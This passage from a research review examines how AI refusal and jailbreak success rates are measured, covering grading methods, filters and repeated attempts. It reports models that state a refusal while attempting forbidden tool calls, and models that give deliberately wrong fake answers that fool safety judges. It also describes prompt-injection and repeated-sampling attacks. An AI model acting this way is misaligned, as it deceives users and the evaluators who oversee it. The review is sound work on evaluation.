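| GLM-4.7 | 7% | 4% | 8% |

A text-only test can greatly overstate how often a model refuses. When GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged tool use, it refused without revealing personal data in 266 of about 756 runs, which would be a refusal rate of 35% on a text-only test. But in 211 of those 266 runs (79.3%), it also attempted a forbidden call. It refused without attempting one in only 55 runs, about 7% of the total.

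Safety instructions helped, but all six models still had cases where the label misstated what the model did. There were 219 such cases, about 5% of the runs under those instructions, and nearly half came from the legal field.

A model with a low GAP rate can still be unsafe. When instructed to use tools, DeepSeek had a GAP rate of only 1% but attempted a forbidden call in half of the runs. The rate was low because DeepSeek rarely refused in words, so its actions rarely contradicted a refusal.

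The cases are harder to interpret because the program scores the final reply, which comes after all the tool calls. A model could open a set of records, recognize that they were private and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira consider this unlikely for the 76% of the 219 cases with exactly one forbidden call, but a model that changed its mind in this way would also make one call and then refuse. The call is still a violation, because the tool descriptions stated that the data was sensitive and a real database would already have released it. But it is less troubling than refusing a user while carrying out the request.

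Part of the GAP rate may also come from the test's safeguards. In a third of the runs, a program blocked forbidden calls, sent the model a denial message and removed personal data from the tools' output. A model that then told the user it couldn't get the data could match a refusal phrase. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases, of which 511 came from the two thirds of runs without blocking. GAP cases therefore made up about 11% of runs with blocking and 6% of runs without it. GPT-5.2's figure of 79.3% combines both kinds of run, so it is probably too high for an agent whose calls aren't blocked.

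In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (FAccT 2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested agents built on several leading models under controlled conditions. The agents produced refusals that followed policy but still proposed unsafe tool actions, in some cases after the refusal. Those later proposals cannot be explained by a model attempting an action first and then deciding against it. Blocking the actions did not always stop the agents from proposing them. Cartagena and Teixeira similarly detected no fall in forbidden attempts when their program blocked them, although their test could have missed a fall of less than about 10 points.

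*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) offers a possible explanation from experiments on three models with public weights. Some changes to a model's internal activations reliably pushed its stated judgment towards blocking an action, but had much less effect on whether it preferred to take the action. Changes aimed directly at the choice of action worked better. The models still carried information about which actions were unsafe, so the problem was that their judgments only weakly influenced their actions, and better recognition of harm might not fix it.

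Text-only grading overstates refusal and makes the gap between stated rules and behavior look smaller than it is. Testers can expose the error by logging every attempted call and scoring it together with the reply from the same run. Separate totals aren't enough, because a model that refuses in half of its runs and attempts a forbidden call in half could be doing both in the same runs or in entirely different ones.

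Even a log of tool calls can be misread. In runs with neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of those runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, so Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less. The scoring program also flagged 3.8% of runs in which the user had made a legitimate request, and 14.2% of such runs for DeepSeek, so a tester needs to include harmless tasks to measure how often the scoring rule wrongly flags a run.

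### Answers that only sound harmful

Models can also cause the opposite error by giving an answer that sounds like harmful help but is deliberately wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) gives an example in which QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

The researchers first gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and had them choose whether to refuse openly, help, or pretend to help, with examples of each option. They repeated the test with five seeds and averaged the results. Many models chose to pretend. Within Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models did so more often, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Across 41 models, this choice was not reliably related to general ability, and switching reasoning on or off in one model family made no significant difference.

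They then told each model to write fake answers, removed the refusals, and gave the rest to eight automated judges. Even models well behind the leading ones consistently fooled the judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes fooled all eight. One judge was a version of StrongREJECT that used GPT-5 mini, a much more capable model than the small judge in Angell and colleagues' study. StrongREJECT is supposed to separate willingness to help from the quality of the help, but it still accepted the fakes. Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to miss harmful answers in general.

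Fake answers raise measured compliance, which makes the gap between stated and actual refusals look larger. Suppose a model openly refuses 70 of 100 requests, fakes an answer to 20 and really helps with 10. A judge that accepts the fakes would report 30% compliance, although the model really helped with only 10% of the requests. The number of violations also depends on how the model's stated rule is worded. Only the 10 helpful answers break "I never give harmful help", but the 20 fakes also break "I always decline openly", which brings the total for that rule to 30.

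The size of this effect in ordinary refusal tests is unknown. One experiment gave models the option of faking compliance, and the other told them to, so neither measures how often they do it unprompted. The paper cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that appeared to comply during safety testing but gave safe answers. These reports show that this happens but don't give a rate.

To find fake answers, a tester has to check whether answers are correct. The researchers used school arithmetic problems reworded around harmful topics so that answers could be checked. They selected problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then told it to give fake answers to harmful questions. A wrong answer to one of these problems was good evidence of deliberate error.

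They used these answers to test a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and was trained on examples of honest and dishonest statements. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms, was 96 for QwQ-32B and 73 for Qwen3-32B, but only 8 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

The probe flagged over 99% of the fake answers that each of three 32-billion-parameter models gave to the harmful requests, and under 5% of their answers to ordinary requests. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the probe detects dishonesty, because it might be responding to harmful subjects. That explanation is less likely given a further experiment with Qwen3-32B, in which the probe classified 96% of the fake answers as deceptive but classified answers that really complied as honest.

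Testers can't run a probe on a closed model without the provider's cooperation, but they could have another model judge its written reasoning and answer. GPT-5 did this about as well as the probe, also scoring 96 on QwQ-32B, but the method requires reasoning that is visible and honest. Without such reasoning, testers need readers who know the subject. Reading the flagged answers would catch many of the false positives that build up over 10,000 answers, but someone who doesn't know chemistry could easily accept a convincing fake answer.

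### Different verdicts on the same answer

A judge may label the same answer differently on repeated runs, even when the answer contains everything needed to label it. Tamba's study of the Japanese safety test, described earlier, found this for borderline items, including at temperature 0. Its 690 grading calls covered two providers, models of three sizes or price levels, and five sampling configurations.

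Some of these verdicts still changed when Tamba forced greedy decoding instead of only requesting it with temperature 0. The items were near the boundary, so the results don't give the error rate for a whole test. Larsen also found some inconsistent labels when checking identical answers.

When a judge labels the same answer inconsistently, the effect on a rate depends on how many labels the rate combines for each answer. In a hypothetical test of 100 fixed answers, a judge always labels 90 as refusals and is equally likely to label each of the other ten a refusal or compliance. The average refusal rate is 95%, and a single round of grading would typically fall within about 1.6 points of it. But if the tester grades every answer five times, about nine of the ten borderline answers will get both labels, and nearly all ten will get at least one compliance label. The model would seem to change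 its behavior on about 9% of requests even though its answers never changed.

Random changes of verdict mostly add noise to an average rate. They make the gap look larger when a tester samples several answers to each request and counts every request with at least one compliant answer, or at least one change of label.

A judge can change its verdict without making a mistake. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) studied judges that choose the safer of two answers and found that some changed their choice between runs at temperature 0. Small calculation differences could tip the result because the judge had rated the two answers almost equally. The answers may have been about equally safe, in which case an even split of votes is more accurate than one firm verdict. The paper recommends running such judges repeatedly and averaging the results.

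*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) supports averaging a judge's repeated scores. In one test, a sycophancy judge scored 30 fixed answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread in an answer's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but at all three temperatures the average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the answers' intended order. However, the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, so they were easier to rank than answers on the border between refusal and partial help.

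A tester can detect unstable verdicts by saving the answers and grading them several times, without running the tested model again. Tamba recommends publishing the judge's rate of disagreement alongside the safety scores. But this check misses any error that the judge makes every time, such as always accepting a fake answer.

Finding consistent errors requires comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels. In the study of persuasion described earlier, Jordan chose 100 answers, mostly of the kinds that seemed hardest to judge, and labeled them without seeing the judges' verdicts. The two judges agreed on 89 of these answers, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of the 89. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges found a refusal or only partial help where Jordan found compliance. Errors in that direction overstate refusal and make the gap look smaller, though eight cases are too few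 to establish a strong pattern.

Searches for refusal phrases can make much larger errors, either overcounting or undercounting refusals. Jordan compared such a search with the judges' labels on 7,664 prompts, with one answer each at the provider's default settings. For GPT-5 mini, the refusal rate was 32.8% by the search and 20.9% by the judges' labels, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the rate was 7.0% by the search and 11.5% by the judges' labels, because that model tends to open its refusals conversationally. Mittal's audit of stated rules also relied partly on refusal phrases, so its scores may contain both kinds of error.

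### Requests that a filter stops

Some refusals don't come from the model at all. Jordan distinguishes three layers at which a commercial service can refuse:

- The provider's input filter stops a request before or during the model's answer.
- The model writes a refusal.
- An output filter removes an answer after the model has written it.

Of the 7,664 prompts given to Opus 5, the input filter stopped 794 and the model wrote a refusal to another 790, so the filter accounted for about half of its apparent refusals. Input filters stopped 146 prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters intervened four times in the whole experiment.

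The filter's share depended heavily on the prompt set. The table gives Opus 5's results with one answer per prompt at default settings. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harmless requests that look harmful, and the other two sets contain harmful ones.

| Prompt set | Stopped by the filter | Refused by the model | Total | Filter's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% | 73.7% |
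| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 28.7% | 45% |
| StrongREJECT | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 17% |
| HarmBench | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% | 37% |

The OR-Bench-Hard total includes blocked requests, so reading it as a measure of the model's caution makes Opus 5 look nearly four times as likely to refuse as it does from its written refusals alone. Leaving out the blocked requests can also mislead. On HarmBench, the filter stopped a third of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused about 91% of the rest. Its written refusals therefore covered only 59.7% of all prompts, compared with 98.4% for Haiku 4.5, which makes Opus 5 look far more permissive.

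These results don't show what Opus 5 would have done with the blocked prompts. Its own refusal rate on HarmBench would be 59.7% if it had answered all of them and 94.3% if it had refused them all. The true rate is probably closer to 94.3%, since the model refused most of the prompts that the filter let through, but the blocked prompts may not be typical.

Counting a filter's blocks as the model's own refusals can shrink or widen the measured gap, depending on the model's stated behavior. If the model's stated behavior is to refuse harmful requests, counting blocks this way can only make the gap look smaller. Mittal's audit counted them this way for o4-mini. For harmless requests, it can make the gap look larger, because a model that correctly stated it would answer is recorded as refusing when the filter blocks the request.

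Jordan separated the layers using the technical information that a service returns with each reply, such as the reason the answer stopped or an error code for a policy block. The text alone isn't enough, because a reply can be empty for unrelated reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a limit of at least 1,024 tokens to return visible text, and GPT-5 mini needed at least 2,048, because their hidden reasoning used up smaller limits. A tester who set a lower limit could mistake the empty replies for refusals.

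Filters can affect the judge too. When Gemini served as a judge, its safety filter sometimes returned an empty string instead of a verdict. Jordan retried with shorter excerpts of the answer and, if the result was still empty, recorded the label as missing.

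## Rates measured with different numbers of attempts

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when every answer is labeled correctly, because one may count single answers while the other counts requests that were each tried hundreds of times. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often rank models and attacks using such comparisons. The main example in their position paper, written at Microsoft and published at NeurIPS, is jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

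They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. Nobody could conclude from these figures that the new drug is better. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise, but one would still measure two-year survival and the other three-year survival.

### What has to match

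An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to define that probability before they compare rates. The definition has to cover which answers count as a success, what range of requests the test represents, what the attacker can do, and how the results of single attempts are combined into one result per request. A comparison is sound if the two probabilities are worth comparing and the measured rates estimate them accurately.

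Many tests use poorly chosen requests. One published comparison of jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, but models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a set partly measures how often models answer harmless requests. Mittal's audit had a similar problem because it counted harmless religious posts as broken rules.

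The judge also has to be equally accurate on both systems, but equal overall accuracy is not enough. In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time on each system and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge more often counts failed attacks as successes on the first system, and successful attacks as failures on the second.

### One try against 392

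Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that varying a model's decoding settings overcame its refusals more often than an established automated attack did. For Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 89% with varied settings and 31% with the automated attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that these rates measure success differently. The decoding method drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge labeled that one. For the automated attack, the judge saw a single answer per request, produced after 500 optimization steps.

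The number of tries alone can produce a gap of this size. If a request has a 1% chance of compliance on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98

When each try has a 1% chance of success, drawing 392 answers instead of one would raise the reported success rate from 1% to 98%. Even at a 0.1% chance per try, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 32% of the time. According to the paper, a fairer comparison would also give the automated attack 392 tries, using the versions of the prompt that it generates as it runs.

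To find out whether the decoding settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings and raised the maximum temperature to 2.0. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests for which at least one of the 49 answers succeeded rose as the temperature increased and as the settings let the model sample from more tokens.

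At higher temperatures, the chance of success on a single try fell for many requests and rose from almost zero to slightly more for others. These changes roughly canceled out in the average, but the small chances add up over 49 tries. The paper concludes that the high success rates came from combining varied answers with a rule that counts a request as successful if any try succeeds. This agrees with Larsen's finding that a higher temperature made labels change more often without raising average compliance.

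Repeating an unaltered prompt can also work about as well as a purpose-built attack. In the original comparison, Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of the 160 prompts mentioned above when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered prompt 50 times at temperature 2.0, and the model complied at least once for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison, which also had about 50 tries per prompt, reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who tests a new attack with many tries show that it beats repeating the unaltered prompt the same number of times.

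The 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model gives harmful help. Many of the prompts were harmless, and the judge was not the one used in the original comparison. Drawing fifty answers per prompt also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. But the same weaknesses affect the jailbreak scores, so the result still gives good reason to doubt that the more elaborate attacks added much.

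### Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5

Publishing the rate for several numbers of attempts avoids part of this problem. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Willison (2025) transcribed the chart from the announcement in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The chart gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

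The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* confirms that these rates come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. They are not refusal rates, because the benchmark mainly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions, even though the user may have asked for something harmless. In its system card, the report on testing that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes the benchmark as a test of tool use with the same three numbers of attempts. The card has one chart for hidden instructions alone and another that adds direct attacks by the user.

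VentureBeat presented the three figures as results from a coding test, but the system card has a separate coding test with much lower rates. VentureBeat's table puts the 4.7% beside 89% for GPT-5, which different testers measured using different attacks. VentureBeat warns in the article that such tests differ in their targets, numbers of attempts and definitions of success, so putting the two figures in the same row is hard to justify.

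The table compares the published rates with what equal, independent attempts would produce. All the models had their reasoning modes switched on.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10 attempts if equal and independent | 100 attempts | 100 attempts if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | almost 100% |
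| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | almost 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | almost 100% |

Every model resisted repeated attacks better than expected from its one-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, ten attempts were about as effective as 8.5 independent attempts with equal chances of success, and a hundred were only about as effective as 21.

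Uneven difficulty could explain this. If attacks had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones. Opus 4.5 may still be vulnerable in the other 37% of scenarios, since a very small chance of success there would look the same after a hundred attempts.

Other results show that difficulty varies this much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in the public competition that supplied the benchmark's attacks, hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of cases and direct attacks in 5.7%. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 50 contests in each of 21 scenarios, all with the model gpt-oss-20b. Attackers won more than 70% of the contests in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three in which they won none.

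The attempts may also depend on each other. The benchmark has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 per scenario, and the researchers found clusters of nearly identical attacks among the successful ones. A model that has resisted one attack will probably resist a close copy, so the copy adds little to the attacker's chances.

The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations. A tester could distinguish them by running several fresh sets of ten attempts in every scenario. If attacks kept succeeding in the same scenarios, the cause would be uneven difficulty. If, within a single scenario, some sets contained many successes and others none, the attempts in a set would depend on one another.

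Anthropic's coding test shows an even larger shortfall, although it uses an attack program that learns from its failures, which should make later attempts more likely to succeed. With standard thinking, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.7% at one attempt and 17.5% at 200. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate at 200 would have been about 75%. In most of the coding scenarios, all 200 attempts evidently failed.

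The number of scenarios also matters. In a similar test of computer use, safeguards lowered the one-attempt rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. All the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios and the apparent rise came from one of them.

The same set of attacks can yield very different success rates, depending on how they are counted. Participants in the public competition made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. The rate is 100% if one success by any participant is enough to count, since every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

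Later figures are lower but come from another benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, which had rates of 0.5% and 5.5% on the same benchmark. Comparing 2.0% with Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts could greatly exaggerate the progress, because the attacks on Opus 5 may have been much weaker.

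### Refusal tests in developers' reports

Anthropic gives less detail about repeated attempts in its refusal tests. The Opus 4.5 system card reports five tests of how the model handles harmful requests.

| Test | Requests or test cases | Answers per request | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in six languages | Not given | Not given | 99.78% harmless answers |
| Conversations of up to 15 turns | 93 | 10 | Failures below 5% in most of ten risk areas |
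| Malicious coding | 150 | Not given | 100% refused |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | 49 | 10 | 77.80% refused, or 97.35% with added safety prompts |
| Malicious computer use | 112 | Not given | 88.39% refused |

The descriptions of these tests don't include a temperature. Anthropic refers readers to the earlier system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its methods. The computer-use test probably drew one answer per request, because the rates for all four Claude models match whole numbers of refusals out of 112, such as 99 for Opus 4.5.

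The 99.78% is an average over answers, with a margin of 0.03 points. That margin fits about 24,000 independent answers if it is one standard error, or about 94,000 if it is a 95% interval. The average and margin don't show how the harmful answers are distributed across requests, so the share of requests that would get at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries could be anywhere from 0.22% to about 89%.

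The Claude Code test has ten answers per prompt, enough to estimate the share of prompts that fail at least once in ten attempts, but Anthropic reports only the average refusal rate. With the added safety prompts, that rate is 97.35%, which means 13 of 490 runs failed. Those 13 failures could come from as few as two prompts or as many as 13, so the share of prompts with at least one failure is between 4% and 27%. Anthropic could calculate the exact share from its existing results.

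The requests have changed between reports too. Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.5 card that its single-answer tests were close to saturation, with scores too near the maximum to separate models. The table of contents in the Opus 4.6 card lists an additional set of harder harmful requests. A lower refusal rate on the harder set would not mean the newer model had become less safe.

Instructions from the developer also affect the result. In its 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on its chat website, claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through developer access without a system prompt. This was true in both single answers and longer conversations. The model's refusal rate is therefore higher on the website than without a system prompt, and a rate measured in one setting does not hold for the other.

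Outside commentary on models from late 2025 suggests that OpenAI and Google reported less detail. VentureBeat notes that the testing company Promptfoo found that the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, and that OpenAI's system card has no equivalent figures. That rise doesn't measure repetition alone, because an attacker in a conversation can build on earlier answers. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi complains that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro and withheld some results, though he also complains that Anthropic withheld results. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and these comments don't show how the companies report on those.

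### What a published rate should state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers can seldom repair this afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records. For a refusal test, a reader needs to know:

- how many requests the test used, where they came from, and why the model should refuse them;
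- the exact model version, its system prompt and reasoning mode, and whether filters or other safeguards were active;
- how many answers the tester drew per request, at what temperature and with what other sampling settings, or that the provider's defaults applied;
- whether each new attempt repeated the same prompt, changed the wording or built on earlier failures, and whether it began a new conversation;
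- whether the rate is a share of answers or a share of requests with at least one success, and in how many attempts;
- how the judge defined refusal and partial help, and how often it was wrong for each model and each kind of attack;
- the margin of error, calculated in a way that treats answers to the same request as related.

The most useful addition would be a file with the number of compliant answers for every request. If c of n independent answers to a request complied, anyone could then estimate its any-of-k rate for any k up to n:

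estimated any-of-k rate = 1 − (ways to choose k answers from the n − c refusals) / (ways to choose k answers from all n)

If one of ten answers is compliant, for example, there are 126 ways to choose five refusals and 252 ways to choose any five answers, so the estimate for five tries is 50%. Averaging the estimates over all requests gives the rate for the whole test. Two testers who drew 10 and 50 answers per request could then compare their models at the same number of tries, provided they used the same requests, decoding settings and judge. The file would contain no harmful text, so a developer could publish it even if the requests and answers had to stay private.

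## Which kinds of request show the largest gaps

Models comply most often with requests for advice and for religious or ethical persuasion, and they most reliably refuse to help with violent and sexual crimes. Five studies broke down their results by subject. The results agree on much of this pattern but conflict on copyright, weapons, hate speech and child exploitation, partly because the studies measured different things.

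| Study | What it measured for each category | Weakest results | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Share of greedy answers that matched the model's stated rule | Religious proselytizing (0.012), risky financial advice (0.156) | 0.66 to 0.72 in the best categories |
| Larsen | Share of a request's answers with its most common label | Copyright (0.568) | Self-harm (0.990) |
| *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* | Share of wordings for which the model predicted its own answer | Weapons for Claude, hate speech for GPT-5.2 (82.2%) | Hate speech for Claude (98.9% to 100%) |
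| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | Share of answers that did not comply, one answer per request | Specialized advice (47%) | Violent crimes (95%) |
| Xie and colleagues | Share of answers that complied, one answer per request, mostly at temperature 0.7 | Legal advice, religious and ethical beliefs (74% to 80%) | Harassment, sexual crimes, crimes involving children (9% to 11%) |

Only Mittal's score measures behavior against a stated rule. A model that complies with half of all requests for advice shows a gap only if its stated rule is to refuse them. High stability and accurate predictions don't prove that a model is safe, since a model that always complied could have both.

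### Results from May 2026

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* mainly examines how models word their refusals, but it also has the most recent results by category. In May 2026, its researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models, four of which they tested both with and without reasoning, making 16 setups. The classifier Llama Guard 3 sorted the requests into 14 categories of 10 to 25 requests each. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer delivered what the user asked for, and its verdicts matched human labels on 95 of 100 answers.

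The table shows the share of answers that did not comply. The paper gives the overall figures for violent crimes, self-harm and specialized advice, and the others are calculated from its rates for each model.

| Category | All 16 setups | Range across setups |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 95% | 85% to 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 91% | 71% to 100% |
| Intellectual property | 84% | 56% to 100% |
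| Hate | 78% | 65% to 91% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 78% | 46% to 92% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 73% | 38% to 100% |
| Defamation | 70% | 17% to 100% |
| Specialized advice | 47% | 20% to 80% |

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The findings agree most clearly on requests for advice. Models usually gave legal advice in SORRY-Bench, broke their stated rules on financial advice in Mittal's audit, and complied with about half of the requests for specialized advice in May 2026. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the studies share many requests. All ten specialized advice requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* come from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied most of Mittal's.

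Larsen found the most stable labels for self-harm requests, and in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which used different requests, 91% of answers in this category did not comply. Models also consistently refused requests about sexual crimes in SORRY-Bench and the May 2026 test, and sexual violence was among Mittal's more consistent categories.

The results for child exploitation requests are harder to reconcile. Models almost always refused them in SORRY-Bench, and Mittal found relatively high consistency, but models complied in more than a fifth of their answers in the May 2026 test. One reason is that Mittal counted requests blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, while *You Shouldn't Have Asked* left them out. The published totals imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46% refusal rate is based on 13 of 25 requests. If all 12 missing answers were refusals, the rate would be 72%.

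GPT-4o complied with six of the 25 requests, and filters can't explain this result because none of its requests were blocked. Some requests may have been misclassified. Seventeen of the 25 come from logs of real conversations, and Llama Guard may have labeled some as child exploitation that a person would have categorized differently. If the labels are right, these six answers are among the most serious failures in any of the studies. Checking the labels would require someone to read the requests and answers.

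### Four possible explanations

Some categories may have large gaps because it is unclear which requests are harmful, and others because the requests may not be harmful at all. The probability of compliance may also be close to one half, so answers to the same request vary. Alternatively, the pattern may come from labeling errors and small samples.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the requests are harmless, a model should comply almost every time, whatever it claims about its policy. If the compliance probability is near one half, repeated answers to one wording should split between compliance and refusal. If the boundary is unclear, developers should disagree, or similar requests should get mixed answers. If the gap is an artefact, it should shrink or disappear when testers change the judge or add requests.

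### Harmless requests with strict stated rules

Religious proselytizing fits the harmless-request explanation best. Three models had a usable stated rule for this category, and they complied with almost every request. DeepSeek and Llama each complied with about 98% of some 200 wordings, which suggests that training had settled their behavior and only the stated rule was wrong. Mittal calls the category a "grey zone" where harm is ambiguous and the training signal unclear, but an unclear signal should have produced mixed answers. Greedy decoding could make a probability of 0.6 look like certainty for one wording, but it's unlikely to do so for nearly all of them.

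The average of 0.012 leaves out o4-mini, which declined to describe its policy on religious writing. Because o4-mini was the most consistent model overall, category averages are lower when it is missing. Even a perfect score from o4-mini would have raised this average only to 0.26, which is still very low.

GPT-4.1's score of zero is less certain because its rule allowed exceptions. The audit formally defines such a rule only by the conditions under which the model complies. Predicting refusal in every other case can therefore make it look as if the model broke its rule when it only described the rule incompletely.

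Financial advice is a similar case, though its average of 0.156 is further from zero than Mittal's main text suggests. Xie and colleagues describe the advice categories as "not inherently offensive", but included them because some developers consider models unqualified to give such advice, and a user who follows bad advice could lose money or come to harm. A request for an investment plan can therefore lead to a harmful answer even when the user means no harm, which makes the category less clear-cut than religious writing.

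### Boundaries that developers draw differently

Models from different developers can treat the same category in opposite ways. In SORRY-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request in the five advice categories, although most other models gave legal advice freely. Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all ten requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o granted most of them. OpenAI's May 2024 guidelines allow discussion of adult topics but not erotica, and GPT-4o refused every request for sexually explicit writing.

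This is good evidence that developers disagree about where harm begins, but not that any one model is uncertain. GPT-4o's behavior on adult topics followed a fairly sharp line, which a model could state accurately if it had learned where the line was. The spread between models in the May 2026 test has the same limitation. On defamation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with 17% of requests and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning with all of them, but each could have a clear policy that differs from the other's.

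Gondil suggests that models predict their answers to weapons requests poorly because the boundary is unclear. Questions about weapons have legitimate uses in history and chemistry, whereas training covers hate speech heavily and leaves less doubt. The Claude results fit this account, with error rates of 14.4% for weapons (13 of 90 wordings) and 1.1% for hate speech (1 of 90).

Gondil claims that weapons were the hardest topic for every model, with accuracy between 85.6% and 91.9%. But GPT-5.2 scored below that range on hate speech, its hardest topic, with about 16 errors in 90 wordings, and on fraud, with 14. Llama's overall accuracy was 80.0%, so if its weapons score was in that range, weapons were not its hardest topic. GPT-5.2's topics differ by only a few wordings of 30 underlying requests, so their ranking could easily change in a new test. The two Claude models differ much more from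 GPT-5.2 on hate speech, and that gap probably reflects the models more than the topic.

### Copyright requests with split answers

Only Larsen has both repeated answers to each request and requests sorted by category, so only that study can directly test for refusal probabilities near one half in each category. It assigned the categories by searching the requests for keywords.

| Category | Requests | Average stability index | Unstable requests (index below 0.8) |
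|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Models complied with copyright requests in 45.9% of answers. The low index shows that answers to the same request received different labels. If a model had always granted about half of the requests and always refused the rest, every request would have an index of 1.

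The answers to copyright requests were probably split among refusals, partial help and full compliance. If each of the 20 answers to a request were equally likely to be a refusal or full compliance, the average index would be about 0.59, because one label usually comes out slightly ahead by chance. The measured average was lower, at 0.568. One of Larsen's examples had two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven compliances.

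Larsen suggests that models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The uncertainty could also lie with the judge. A model asked for a passage from a novel might summarize it, quote two lines or invent something in the author's style, and the judge has to decide how much of this counts as help. Larsen did not break down the test of different scoring rules by category, so it is unclear how much a compliance probability near one half reflects the model's uncertainty and how much it reflects ambiguous labels.

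Larsen also doesn't state which model or judge produced the category figures. They imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but the highest total reported for any single model is about 125 across all categories. Either some requests belonged to more than one category or the figures combine different sets of answers. Copyright probably still ranks first, because it is so far ahead of the other categories.

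Newer models may behave differently. In the May 2026 test, GPT-5, GPT-5.3 and all the Claude models refused all ten intellectual property requests, while Gemini, Grok, Llama 70B and the Qwen models refused only 56% to 70%. Copyright requests therefore don't inherently lead to unstable refusals, but the test used only one answer per request, so it can't show how stable these newer refusals are.

### Small samples and missing answers

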